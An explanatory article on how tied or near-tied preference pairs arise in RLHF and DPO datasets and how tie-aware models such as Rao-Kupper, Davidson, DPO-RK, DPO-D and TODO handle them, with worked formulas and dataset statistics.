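# Tied preferences in RLHF and DPO training data: how they are handled and whether including them helps

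## How do reward models and DPO learn from preference pairs, and why is a tie a problem for them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model using people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for qualities such as tone or helpfulness, which are hard to specify as rules but easier to recognise when comparing two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method, which starts with a model that already follows instructions. Developers collect judgments about which of two responses is better, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and then train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same judgments without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov,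 Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to reach the same goal.

Both methods assume that one response in every pair was judged better. But often the two responses are about equally good, and a judge would call a tie if given the option. Published results on how to handle ties appear to conflict. Adding them to the training data makes ordinary DPO worse in some experiments, while in others it produces better reward models, or models that rely less on irrelevant features such as length.

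### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a judgment of which is better. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. One response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout, while the other opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks it. The first is plainly better for this prompt, so this is a clear pair (some papers say "strict preference"). The judge may be a person, another language model or an automatic check of the rule. The label is only relative, since one response can be better than the other even if both are wrong, as Lambert points out.

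Now suppose that the prompt is "Name a prime number below ten", and that the responses are "3" and "7". Both are correct and equally short, and nothing in the prompt favours either, so the pair is tied. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a "Ties" subset of prompts like this, each with several correct answers. Near-ties fall between the poems and the primes. Their responses differ only slightly in quality, regardless of how the pair is labelled.

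### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model's loss

To learn from such pairs, developers need a formula that links the quality of two responses to the judge's choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden strength, which is a positive number, and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e^r, where r is its reward, then

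P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(d), where d = r_A − r_B.

Here d is the reward margin, and σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives A a 50 per cent chance of winning, a margin of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a margin of 4 gives 98 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

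A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it by making the recorded judgments as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ(d),

where d is now the reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser. The loss is 2.13 at a margin of −2, 0.69 at zero and 0.13 at a margin of 2. Training therefore raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's, and the pull is strongest on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. How strongly the judge felt does not enter the formula. Some annotation schemes do ask for a degree of preference on an eight-point scale, but developers have commonly reduced the answer to a binary label before training the reward model, according to Lambert.

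### How DPO does without the reward model

In RLHF the reward model then guides the training of the language model itself, which in this role bears the name "policy". The aim of that training is to maximise

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy).

The reference policy is the model this stage starts from. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over responses the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted on, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring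 answers.

DPO comes from solving this objective on paper. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises it is

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where y is a response to the given prompt and π_ref is the reference policy. In words, the best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. Z is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it expensive to estimate and the formula hard to use directly. But the equation also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

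r(y) = β log [π_best(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains for each response, β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], is the implicit reward. The margin in DPO is the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser,

d = β log [π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β log [π(loser) / π_ref(loser)],

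and the loss is −log σ(d), exactly as for the reward model. Developers can now train the policy on the preference pairs directly, with no reinforcement learning. Nor does the loss need a separate KL term, since the limit on movement enters through the reference policy, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

Each DPO update pushes the winner's log probability up and the loser's down, with more weight on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two, and Lambert describes a common pattern in which both probabilities fall during training and the loser's falls further.

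When β is small, a moderate preference can move the DPO policy a very long way from the reference policy. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula for the policy that DPO would ideally reach when judges choose A over B with a known probability. If judges choose A three times in four, the odds in favour of A are 3 to 1, and the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's ratio of A's probability to B's by 3^(1/β). This factor is 9 when β = 0.5 and 59,049 when β = 0.1.

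### Why a tie does not fit

For a tied pair the odds are 1 to 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. So for any value of β, the ideal policy keeps the two responses' probabilities in the same ratio as the reference policy, and the ideal margin is zero. The Bradley-Terry model can therefore represent equally good responses, but it has no third outcome for a tie. If "3" and "7" have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning and gives the answer "equal" no chance. A judge who thinks they are equal cannot report that in a form the model can use, which is why Chen and colleagues write that DPO in its original form "does not allow for ties".

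The lack of a tie outcome would do little harm if every pair had many independent judgments. About half would favour "3" and half "7", and their gradients would cancel at a margin of zero. With only one label per pair, there is no opposing label to cancel its effect. If that label favours "7", the loss −log σ(d) has no minimum at any finite margin. The size of its gradient is σ(−d), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Training therefore keeps pushing the margin wider, though less strongly as it grows, and at a given margin the push is exactly as strong for the two primes as for the two poems. Lambert considers it a core weakness of DPO that the optimisation only ever works to widen the gap.

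In DPO, the policy usually starts as a copy of the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero at first, and so is the margin between any two responses. Zero is the ideal margin for a tied pair, so the first update on that pair moves the policy away from the ideal.

Near-ties cause a milder form of the same problem. If the true margin is 0.1, judges would split about 52 to 48. One judge's label has the same effect on the loss as a label on which all of them would agree, and nearly half the time it favours the slightly worse response. Other pairs can limit the error, because one network scores all the pairs and cannot fit each label separately. Whether they do depends on what the arbitrary labels have in common. If judges who see no difference in quality tend to pick the longer response, the labels on tied pairs consistently favour length, and the model can learn that preference.

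### The options for a tied pair

Developers can treat a tied pair in several ways:

- They can drop it, as the developers of Meta's Llama 3 did with samples whose responses were similar, according to Chen and colleagues.
- They can make the judge name a winner anyway, although *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward model fitted to such forced choices misstates how strong the preferences are.
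- They can balance the labels, either by drawing the winner at random or by including the pair twice, once in each order.
- They can use a soft label, which replaces the definite winner with a target probability of 0.5.
- They can replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that has a tie as a third outcome, such as the Rao-Kupper model or the Davidson model.

### What "it helps" can mean

Claims that ties help or hurt training refer to different results, and an improvement in one need not bring an improvement in another.

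One possible gain is a more accurate reward model. Accuracy usually means the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, reports accuracy on RewardBench, an early collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and an inferior response. Accuracy is of little use on ties because a tied pair has no correct winner, so a reward model isn't penalized for scoring "7" far above "3" when both are equally good. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* partly addresses this. Part of its score depends on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. The second condition is included because, if the spread were larger, the policy trained later in RLHF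 would get a stronger signal to favour one correct answer over another than to be correct.

Another outcome is a better policy, which researchers judge by its responses. Chen and colleagues measure the quality of the policy's translations and how often its summaries beat those written by people. They plot these scores against the KL divergence from the reference policy, as Rafailov and colleagues had done. A policy can score higher simply by moving further from the reference policy, so the plot lets readers compare two training sets at the same divergence. Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the policy because it measures only which response scores higher, while policy training also depends on the size of the margin.

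Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Tie Learning* that adding ties can reduce a model's reliance on spurious features, which are properties that predict the label in training but do not make a response better. The benefit would appear on data unlike the training set. For example, if longer responses won most of the training comparisons, a model can do well on similar test pairs by favouring length, then fail on prompts where the short response is the right one. An ordinary test set may not show the gain, and may even show a loss, because length still predicts the winner there and a model that has stopped using it gets fewer pairs right.

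## Why do preference datasets contain ties, and how common are they?

Preference datasets contain ties for several unrelated reasons, and some pairs are labeled as ties even though the responses are not equally good.

### How ties arise

Developers often generate both responses in a pair with the same model, so the two can be very similar. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* gives an example from HH-RLHF, an early public set of preference pairs that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks "What kind of running are you interested in?", and the other asks "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

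Two responses can be tied or nearly tied even when they come from different models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 pairs in which the two responses always come from different models. The labels in the multilingual part still cluster around zero. One reason they suggest is that those prompts were easier, which would leave smaller differences between strong and weak models.

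In other pairs, one response is better but the judge cannot tell. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, contains incorrect responses that its developers made by inserting an error into a correct one, sometimes by changing a single word. A judge who overlooks the error has no reason to prefer either version. A judge may also lack the expertise to tell which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) cites a question about finding a generator of a multiplicative group, to which one response recommends the Pollard rho algorithm and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes. A judge who doesn't know number theory has little basis for choosing between them.

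A response can also be better on one criterion and worse on another. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model in the same study listed factors to consider in 356 words, while another said in 53 words that it depends on the person. The longer response is more informative but takes longer to read. Such a conflict doesn't always end in a tie. The dataset card for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* includes a request to change one sign in a program. One response gives the whole corrected program with an apology that an annotator thought was mistaken, and the other gives only the changed line. All three annotators rated the response with the whole program "better", not just slightly better.

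Questions with a checkable answer, like the earlier request for a prime number, produce ties whenever both answers are right and nothing else counts. In RM-Bench's code problems, only correctness matters, so two working programs tie. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to also consider comments and coding style, which can separate two working programs.

Coarse rating scales also create ties. Annotators for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and two responses that both deserve a 3 may not be equally good. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare the same responses directly. The annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

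AI judges can also produce ties through position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. A judge that always picks the first response will choose A when A comes first and B when B comes first. Developers who try both orders may record these contradictory verdicts as a tie, although neither verdict was a tie. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that put this bias at 25 to 75 per cent for GPT-4 and Claude. Their human annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. Stronger models may have produced more of the second responses, so bias may not account for all of this small gap.

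Finally, ties can appear when developers combine several annotators' answers. If two annotators find Response 1 slightly better (−1 each) and a third finds Response 2 slightly better (+1), the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair looks like a tie even though no annotator called it one.

### What a tie label can mean

A tie reflects true indifference when the judge considers the responses equal and would say so again if asked. For example, "3" and "7" are equally good answers to a request for a prime number. The right target for such a pair is a margin of zero, which a soft label of 0.5 expresses exactly.

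Two responses are incomparable, rather than equal, when the judge sees that each is better in some respect but has no settled way to trade one advantage against the other. Correcting a small flaw in one response helps to tell the two cases apart. If the responses were truly equal, the corrected one should now be better, whereas a judge who can't weigh detail against brevity may remain undecided. A single reward number for each response cannot represent incomparability, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered. Training the margin between the rewards to zero treats one response's detail as worth exactly as much as the other's brevity, a judgment the judge never made, and the model may apply the same tradeoff to other pairs. Reward models can instead score each criterion separately, as some in *HelpSteer2-Preference* do for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity,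 but developers still have to combine the scores into one to train a policy with RLHF.

When a tie comes from disagreement, each judge has a definite preference, but the preferences conflict. One prompt in *Diverging Preferences* asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and annotators split between a response that rejects the idea and one that describes some methods. If the split is even, a target of 0.5 correctly gives the probability that the next annotator will prefer either response, but it doesn't reflect any individual annotator's view. Developers may prefer instead to keep the individual votes, learn how much opinions vary, or set a rule for such prompts.

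When a tie comes from noise, one response is better but some labels are wrong, perhaps because an annotator overlooked an error. More labels would tend to reveal the better response. Training the margin to zero would discard a real preference, so it is better to collect more labels or drop the pair.

One label per pair cannot distinguish these situations. Collecting several labels helps, especially if annotators also report how strong their preference is. Indifferent annotators forced to choose will tend to give slight preferences in both directions, while annotators who truly disagree may give strong ones.

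### How often annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied individual annotators' answers in two datasets that had previously been available only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call either response slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. For HelpSteer2, the researchers took the difference between an annotator's two helpfulness scores as their preference. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where everyone had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

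To find out why, the researchers read samples from both datasets and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common cause, found in 38 per cent of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 44 per cent of those from HelpSteer2. Formatting was a cause in 20 and 32 per cent, prompts open to more than one reading in 20 and 22 per cent, and errors in the responses in 14 and 24 per cent. In MultiPref, 20 per cent of the diverging pairs involved two refusals worded differently. These shares are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (Cohen's κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was just under 0.6). Still, they attribute most disagreement to taste or interpretation, which more careful annotation would not remove.

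Studies of preference data commonly find that annotators as a group tend to favour long responses, but individual annotators often differ about how much detail they want. The majority label records only that the longer response won, so a reward model trained on it gets no information about those differences.

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models reflect disagreement among annotators. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B and measured, on pairs outside the training data, the Bradley-Terry probability that the response each model scored higher would win, which is always at least 50 per cent. For the model trained on MultiPref's majority labels, this probability averaged 79 per cent on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, 80 per cent on diverging pairs, and 82 per cent on those where each response had an annotator who significantly preferred it. It averaged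 66 per cent on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

The model was therefore less confident on agreed ties, though 66 per cent still corresponds to a margin of about 0.7, where the ideal is zero. It was about as confident on diverging preferences as on agreed ones. The researchers also trained on every annotator's label separately, so that a three-to-one split was no longer treated the same as a unanimous vote. This lowered the model's confidence to 67 per cent on agreed preferences, 66 on diverging ones and 58 on agreed ties, but still did not separate the first two groups.

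As a remedy, they proposed a reward model that predicts an average and a variance for each response, trained to match the whole spread of annotators' answers. They scored models on how well each distinguished diverging pairs from agreed ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.46 and 0.48 for ordinary Bradley-Terry models, and predicted the preferred response about as accurately as they did. A developer who used it to filter out contested pairs would still make many mistakes.

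AI judges also treated pairs that annotators disagreed on much like pairs with an agreed preference. With a standard judging prompt, the judge named a winner in 74 per cent of MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged, 73 per cent where they agreed on a preference and 43 per cent where they agreed on a tie. When annotators diverged over a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge favoured the compliant response in 68 per cent of cases and the refusal in 18 per cent. Labels from such a judge would record these disagreements as a consistent preference for compliance.

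### How annotation schemes record or hide ties

HelpSteer2-Preference annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better) with no zero, or marked both responses as invalid if they were too bad for choosing a winner to be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would not avoid choosing and would look harder for small differences. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. They dropped pairs whose three answers lay more than two points apart, and a further 22 per cent because the average rounded to zero, which they regarded as a sign of low confidence. This left 7,118 pairs.

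No annotator could answer 0, and the two-point limit excludes combinations such as −2 and 1. A zero based on three answers must therefore come from two votes of "slightly better" for one response and one for the other. Strong disagreement never appears as a zero because the two-point limit removes it.

The same rules also turn some true ties into apparent preferences. Suppose two responses are equally good and every annotator picks one of the "slightly better" options at random. Three annotators will all pick the same response a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three must pick the same response, so keeping the three most similar answers always gives a unanimous label. Wang and colleagues report that agreement between annotators, measured with a version of κ that gives large disagreements more weight, rose from 0.49 in the raw answers to 0.84 after this selection, and to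 0.88 after the zeros were removed. Some of that rise is automatic, since the procedure removes the answers that disagree.

HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same scale and averaging, but Wang and colleagues released the zeros with the rest of the data, although they did not train their own reward models on them. The labels in the general, science and code parts peak near −2 and 2, while those in the multilingual part peak near 0. They suspect that this difference comes from easier prompts and from the two annotation companies training people differently. Scale AI's annotators, who labeled the English parts, may have learned to give stronger judgments than Translated's annotators, who labeled the multilingual part. If so, how often zeros occur depends partly on which company supplied the annotators.

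The zeros in the data are easy to misread. NVIDIA's dataset card defines a score of 0 as Response 1 being "about the same" as Response 2, but annotators could not give that answer. A loading script for DPO, NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, handles a zero by using Response 1 as both the winner and the loser, and issues a warning that the better response is unknown. The margin between a response and itself is always zero, so the loss stays at 0.69 with zero gradient, and the pair takes up a place in the training batch without changing the policy. A soft label of 0.5 would instead pull the margin between the two actual responses towards zero.

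Other schemes record weak preferences that developers later discard. Llama 3's annotators rated the response they preferred as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than the other. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta treated the first two grades alike in training and discarded pairs with the other two. The discarded pairs were near-ties rather than ties, because the annotators still had a weak preference for one response.

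Some schemes, such as MultiPref's, let the judge declare a tie. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing the responses of two unnamed models, can vote for a tie or for "both are bad". But even an explicit tie need not mean that the responses are equal. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators' answers, converted to numbers, average out to the share of people who prefer a given response. If that share is 80 per cent, and "better" counts as 1, "same" as 0.5 and "worse" as 0, the average is right when 60 per cent of annotators answer "better" and 40 per cent "same". If annotators can only answer "better" or "worse", 80 per cent must answer "better". The same pair can therefore produce a tie 40 per cent of the time or never, depending on the scale.

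### How common ties are

The available tie rates differ widely, and each depends on what counts as a tie.

| Dataset | What counts as a tie | Share of pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 500 test pairs | Most annotators called it a tie | 28% | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, 576 test pairs | Most annotators gave both responses the same helpfulness score | 20% | Zhang and colleagues |
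| HelpSteer2 | The final helpfulness scores are equal | 27% | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Forced choices average to zero | 22% | Wang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3 70B says that the responses are equally good | 0.5% | *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2 72B says that the responses are equally good | 2.2% | *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* |

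The figures based on human judgments all lie between 20 and 28 per cent, but two definitions of a tie can give similar rates and still pick out different pairs. The percentages that Wang and colleagues give for HelpSteer2 imply that only about 15 per cent of pairs are tied both by the final ratings and by the averaged forced choices. Another 12 per cent have equal ratings but a winner in the forced choices, and 7 per cent have unequal ratings but no winner. More than half of the ties under either definition are also ties under the other, but the choice of definition would still change which pairs a researcher trains on as ties.

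The AI labels for HH-RLHF give much lower tie rates. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, judged whether the two responses in each pair were equally good, answering only "Yes" or "No". Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties and Qwen marked 3,553. The paper, which also trains models on these labels, suggests that Qwen's criteria may have been too loose. Without human labels for the same pairs, it is equally possible that Llama's were too strict.

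Both counts look small next to the paper's own argument for modelling ties. It argues that people often see two responses as tied when their rewards barely differ, and that many HH-RLHF pairs have a margin near zero, as estimated by ten reward models trained on the dataset. It also reports that 83.6 per cent of the pairs have an average margin between −0.6 and 2.94. That range is too wide to reveal much about ties, because at a margin of 2.94 the Bradley-Terry model gives the better response a 95 per cent chance of winning.

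A margin near zero also does not show that people would find the responses equal. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*, and the average margin is 0.0. One response lists themes, including the temptations of London and Oliver as a victim of a harsh society. The other moves from poverty in the novel to the lives that parents want for their children. Many readers would prefer the list, so the zero may only mean that these reward models failed to detect a difference in quality.

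The yes-or-no question probably has the opposite fault of missing most near-ties, because a model can answer "No" as soon as it detects any difference. Human annotators would probably mark far more HH-RLHF pairs as tied than either model did, judging by the 28 per cent tie rate in MultiPref, although MultiPref's prompts and responses differ from those in HH-RLHF.

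## How can a model of choice include a tie as an outcome?

The Bradley-Terry model has no tie outcome. Statisticians faced this problem long before language models, in experiments where people compared products by taste or touch and sometimes noticed no difference. Agresti (1992) lists three models that allow a "no preference" answer, by Glenn and David (1960), Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). The last two extend Bradley-Terry directly, and Chen and colleagues built a version of DPO on each.

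### The Rao-Kupper model

There is another way to arrive at Bradley-Terry, and it shows where a tie could fit. Suppose that a judge does not perceive the reward margin d exactly. The judge perceives d plus a random error, and picks A whenever the result is positive. If the error follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, then

P(A wins) = ¼ ∫ sech²(y/2) dy, from y = −d to infinity, = σ(d).

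The function under the integral is the logistic density, and the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. On this account the judge names a winner however tiny the perceived difference is. Rao and Kupper thought this unrealistic, because some judges' perception is not sharp enough for small differences. They added a threshold, α. A wins if the perceived difference is above α, B wins if it is below −α, and anything in between is a tie. Shifting the limit of the integral gives

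- P(A wins) = σ(d − α)
- P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)
- P(tie) = (ν² − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α), where ν = e^α.

The tie probability is what remains after subtracting the two wins from 1. The same model in terms of the strengths λ = e^r is

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B),

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) λ_A λ_B / [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)].

The model calculates A's probability of winning as if B were ν times as strong, and B's as if A were ν times as strong. The remaining probability is the probability of a tie. When ν = 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

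### The Davidson model

Davidson started from a rule about choice in general. Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, implies that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its strength. The ratio between two options' chances then does not depend on what else is on offer. For a comparison with a tie option, this means that

P(A wins) / P(B wins) = λ_A / λ_B,

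just as in Bradley-Terry. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. At a margin of 1 the strengths are in the ratio 2.7 to 1, but with ν = 3 the Rao-Kupper model has A winning 4.4 times as often as B.

The axiom alone does not settle how often ties occur. Davidson added the condition that the chance of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which is the square root of their product. It is high when both responses have a fair chance and low when one of them nearly always wins. Write the chances of winning as cλ_A and cλ_B, and the chance of a tie as 2ν times their geometric mean, or 2νc√(λ_A λ_B). The three must sum to one, which fixes c:

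P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B)).

Dividing through by λ_A gives the probabilities as functions of the margin:

- P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2))
- P(B wins) = e^(−d) × P(A wins)
- P(tie) = 2νe^(−d/2) × P(A wins).

Here it is ν = 0 that brings back Bradley-Terry.

When ν = 1, the denominator becomes a perfect square, so A wins with probability σ(d/2)², B wins with probability σ(−d/2)², and a tie has probability 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). A judge would produce the same probabilities by making two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, each at half the margin, and declaring a tie whenever the two disagreed. Developers who show a pair to an AI judge in both orders and record contradictory verdicts as a tie follow the same rule, although the two verdicts are not independent in practice because of position bias.

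### What the tie parameter means

For two equally good responses, the chance of a tie is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) in the Rao-Kupper model and ν/(ν + 1) in the Davidson model. The two parameters are on different scales, so setting ν = 1 rules out ties in Rao-Kupper but makes equal responses tie half the time in Davidson. To get a tie rate of t for equal responses, a developer would set ν to (1 + t)/(1 − t) for Rao-Kupper and to t/(1 − t) for Davidson.

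Chen and colleagues assumed that equal responses tie half the time, which gives ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper (α = 1.10) and ν = 1 for Davidson. At a margin of 1, A's strength is e, or about 2.718, times B's. In the Rao-Kupper model A then wins with probability 2.718/(2.718 + 3) = 0.475, and B with probability 1/(1 + 3 × 2.718) = 0.109, which leaves 0.415 for a tie. In the Davidson model the denominator is 1 + 0.368 + 2 × 0.607 = 2.581. A wins with probability 1/2.581 = 0.387, B with 0.368/2.581 = 0.143, and the chance of a tie is 0.470. The same calculation at other margins gives:

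| Margin | Bradley-Terry: A wins | Rao-Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 / 0.500 / 0.250 | 0.250 / 0.500 / 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.475 / 0.415 / 0.109 | 0.387 / 0.470 / 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.711 / 0.246 / 0.043 | 0.534 / 0.393 / 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.948 / 0.046 / 0.006 | 0.776 / 0.210 / 0.014 |

The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models differ in which votes become ties. At a margin of 1, Bradley-Terry predicts that about 73 of 100 judges choose A and 27 choose B. If the judges can also declare a tie, the Davidson model predicts that 47 per cent of each group will do so. The Rao-Kupper model predicts that 35 per cent of A's supporters and 59 per cent of B's will. Most judges who preferred B, the worse response, did so because of a small error in perception, so a larger share of them perceive a difference that falls within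 the threshold for a tie.

The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models also differ at large margins. As the margin d grows, the Davidson tie rate shrinks in proportion to e^(−d/2) and the Rao-Kupper rate roughly in proportion to e^(−d). At a margin of 4, Davidson predicts a tie in 21 per cent of judgments and Rao-Kupper in 5 per cent. Repeated judgments of the same pairs could show which model is closer to how people behave. Chen and colleagues used both models, and could not check this because they knew of no substantial preference dataset with ties marked by people.

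In both models, one value of ν applies to every prompt and judge, and every tie counts as the same evidence that the margin is small. This is a strong assumption because ties have varied causes.

### The losses of DPO-RK and DPO-D

Either model can easily be used in DPO because, like Bradley-Terry, it depends on the rewards only through d, so the term Z cancels as before. Chen and colleagues keep DPO's definition of the margin and flag each training pair as clear or tied. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded outcome. They call the two versions DPO-RK and DPO-D.

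| | Loss for a clear pair | Loss for a tied pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(d) | none |
| DPO-RK | −log σ(d − α) | −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(ν² − 1) |
| DPO-D | log(1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2)) | log(1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2)) + d/2 − log 2ν |

For a tied pair either response can come first, since swapping them changes the sign of d and leaves the loss the same.

The loss for a tied pair is built from the losses for clear pairs. In the Rao-Kupper model, the chance of a tie is a constant times the product of the two chances of winning. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the DPO-RK loss for a tied pair is the clear-pair loss with A as the winner, plus the clear-pair loss with B as the winner, minus a constant. A tied pair therefore has the same effect on training as two clear pairs with opposite winners. In the Davidson model, the chance of a tie depends on the square root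 of the product, so the DPO-D loss is the average of the two clear-pair losses instead of their sum.

With no tied pairs in the data, DPO-RK reduces to ordinary DPO with the fixed offset α subtracted from the margin. Chen and colleagues point out that this matches an existing method, DPO with an offset (ODPO), when ODPO uses the same offset for all pairs. ODPO normally varies the offset with the difference between the two responses' quality scores, and it has no loss for ties.

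### How the losses move the margin

The gradient of each loss shows how hard a pair pushes on the margin. For a clear pair the push is σ(−d) in DPO and σ(α − d) in DPO-RK. In DPO-D it is

(e^(−d) + νe^(−d/2)) / (1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2)),

which simplifies to σ(−d/2) when ν = 1. For a tied pair it is σ(α − d) − σ(α + d) in DPO-RK, and in DPO-D it is the clear-pair push minus one half. Multiplying by β gives the effect on the log ratio of the two responses' probabilities. The table uses ν = 3 for DPO-RK and ν = 1 for DPO-D, and a positive number means that the pair pushes the margin up.

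| Current margin | DPO, clear | DPO-RK, clear | DPO-D, clear | DPO-RK, tied | DPO-D, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

Clear pairs always push the margin up, as in ordinary DPO. Tied pairs pull it back toward zero from either side and have no effect at zero. Since DPO training starts from a margin of zero, the first update on a tied pair now doesn't change the policy. The pull in DPO-RK is three times as strong as in DPO-D at small margins and about twice as strong at very large ones. With these losses, Chen and colleagues could add tied pairs to training without the drop in quality they saw with ordinary DPO.

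The two models balance preferences and ties differently. Suppose one judge prefers A to B and another calls the same pair a tie. The combined loss is lowest at a margin of 1.27 in DPO-RK and 2.20 in DPO-D, because a tie pulls the margin toward zero less strongly in DPO-D. If β is 0.5, the ideal policy would multiply the reference policy's ratio of A's probability to B's by about 13 under DPO-RK and 81 under DPO-D. Margins from the two models therefore can't be compared directly, and the same β may move the two policies by different amounts.

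DPO-RK also widens the margin between the two responses more than DPO does on every pair labelled as a clear preference. This helps if the label is right, but if an annotator was forced to pick a winner from a tied pair, DPO-RK will widen an unwarranted margin more than DPO would. The method therefore depends on ties being labelled as ties.

### TODO and its relation to Rao-Kupper

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, proposed what they call the Tie-rank Oriented Bradley-Terry model (TOBT), and a training method based on it, Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO). They present TOBT as a new model inspired by Rao and Kupper. They too start from the integral and move its limit by a positive number α, and with φ = e^α they arrive at

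P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + φλ_B),

P(tie) = (φ² − 1) λ_A λ_B / [(λ_A + φλ_B)(λ_B + φλ_A)].

With φ written as ν, this is the Rao-Kupper model exactly. The TODO losses are also the same as those of DPO-RK. For a tied pair, Guo and colleagues write the loss as

−log [(e^(2α) − 1) / ((1 + e^(d+α))(1 + e^(−d+α)))],

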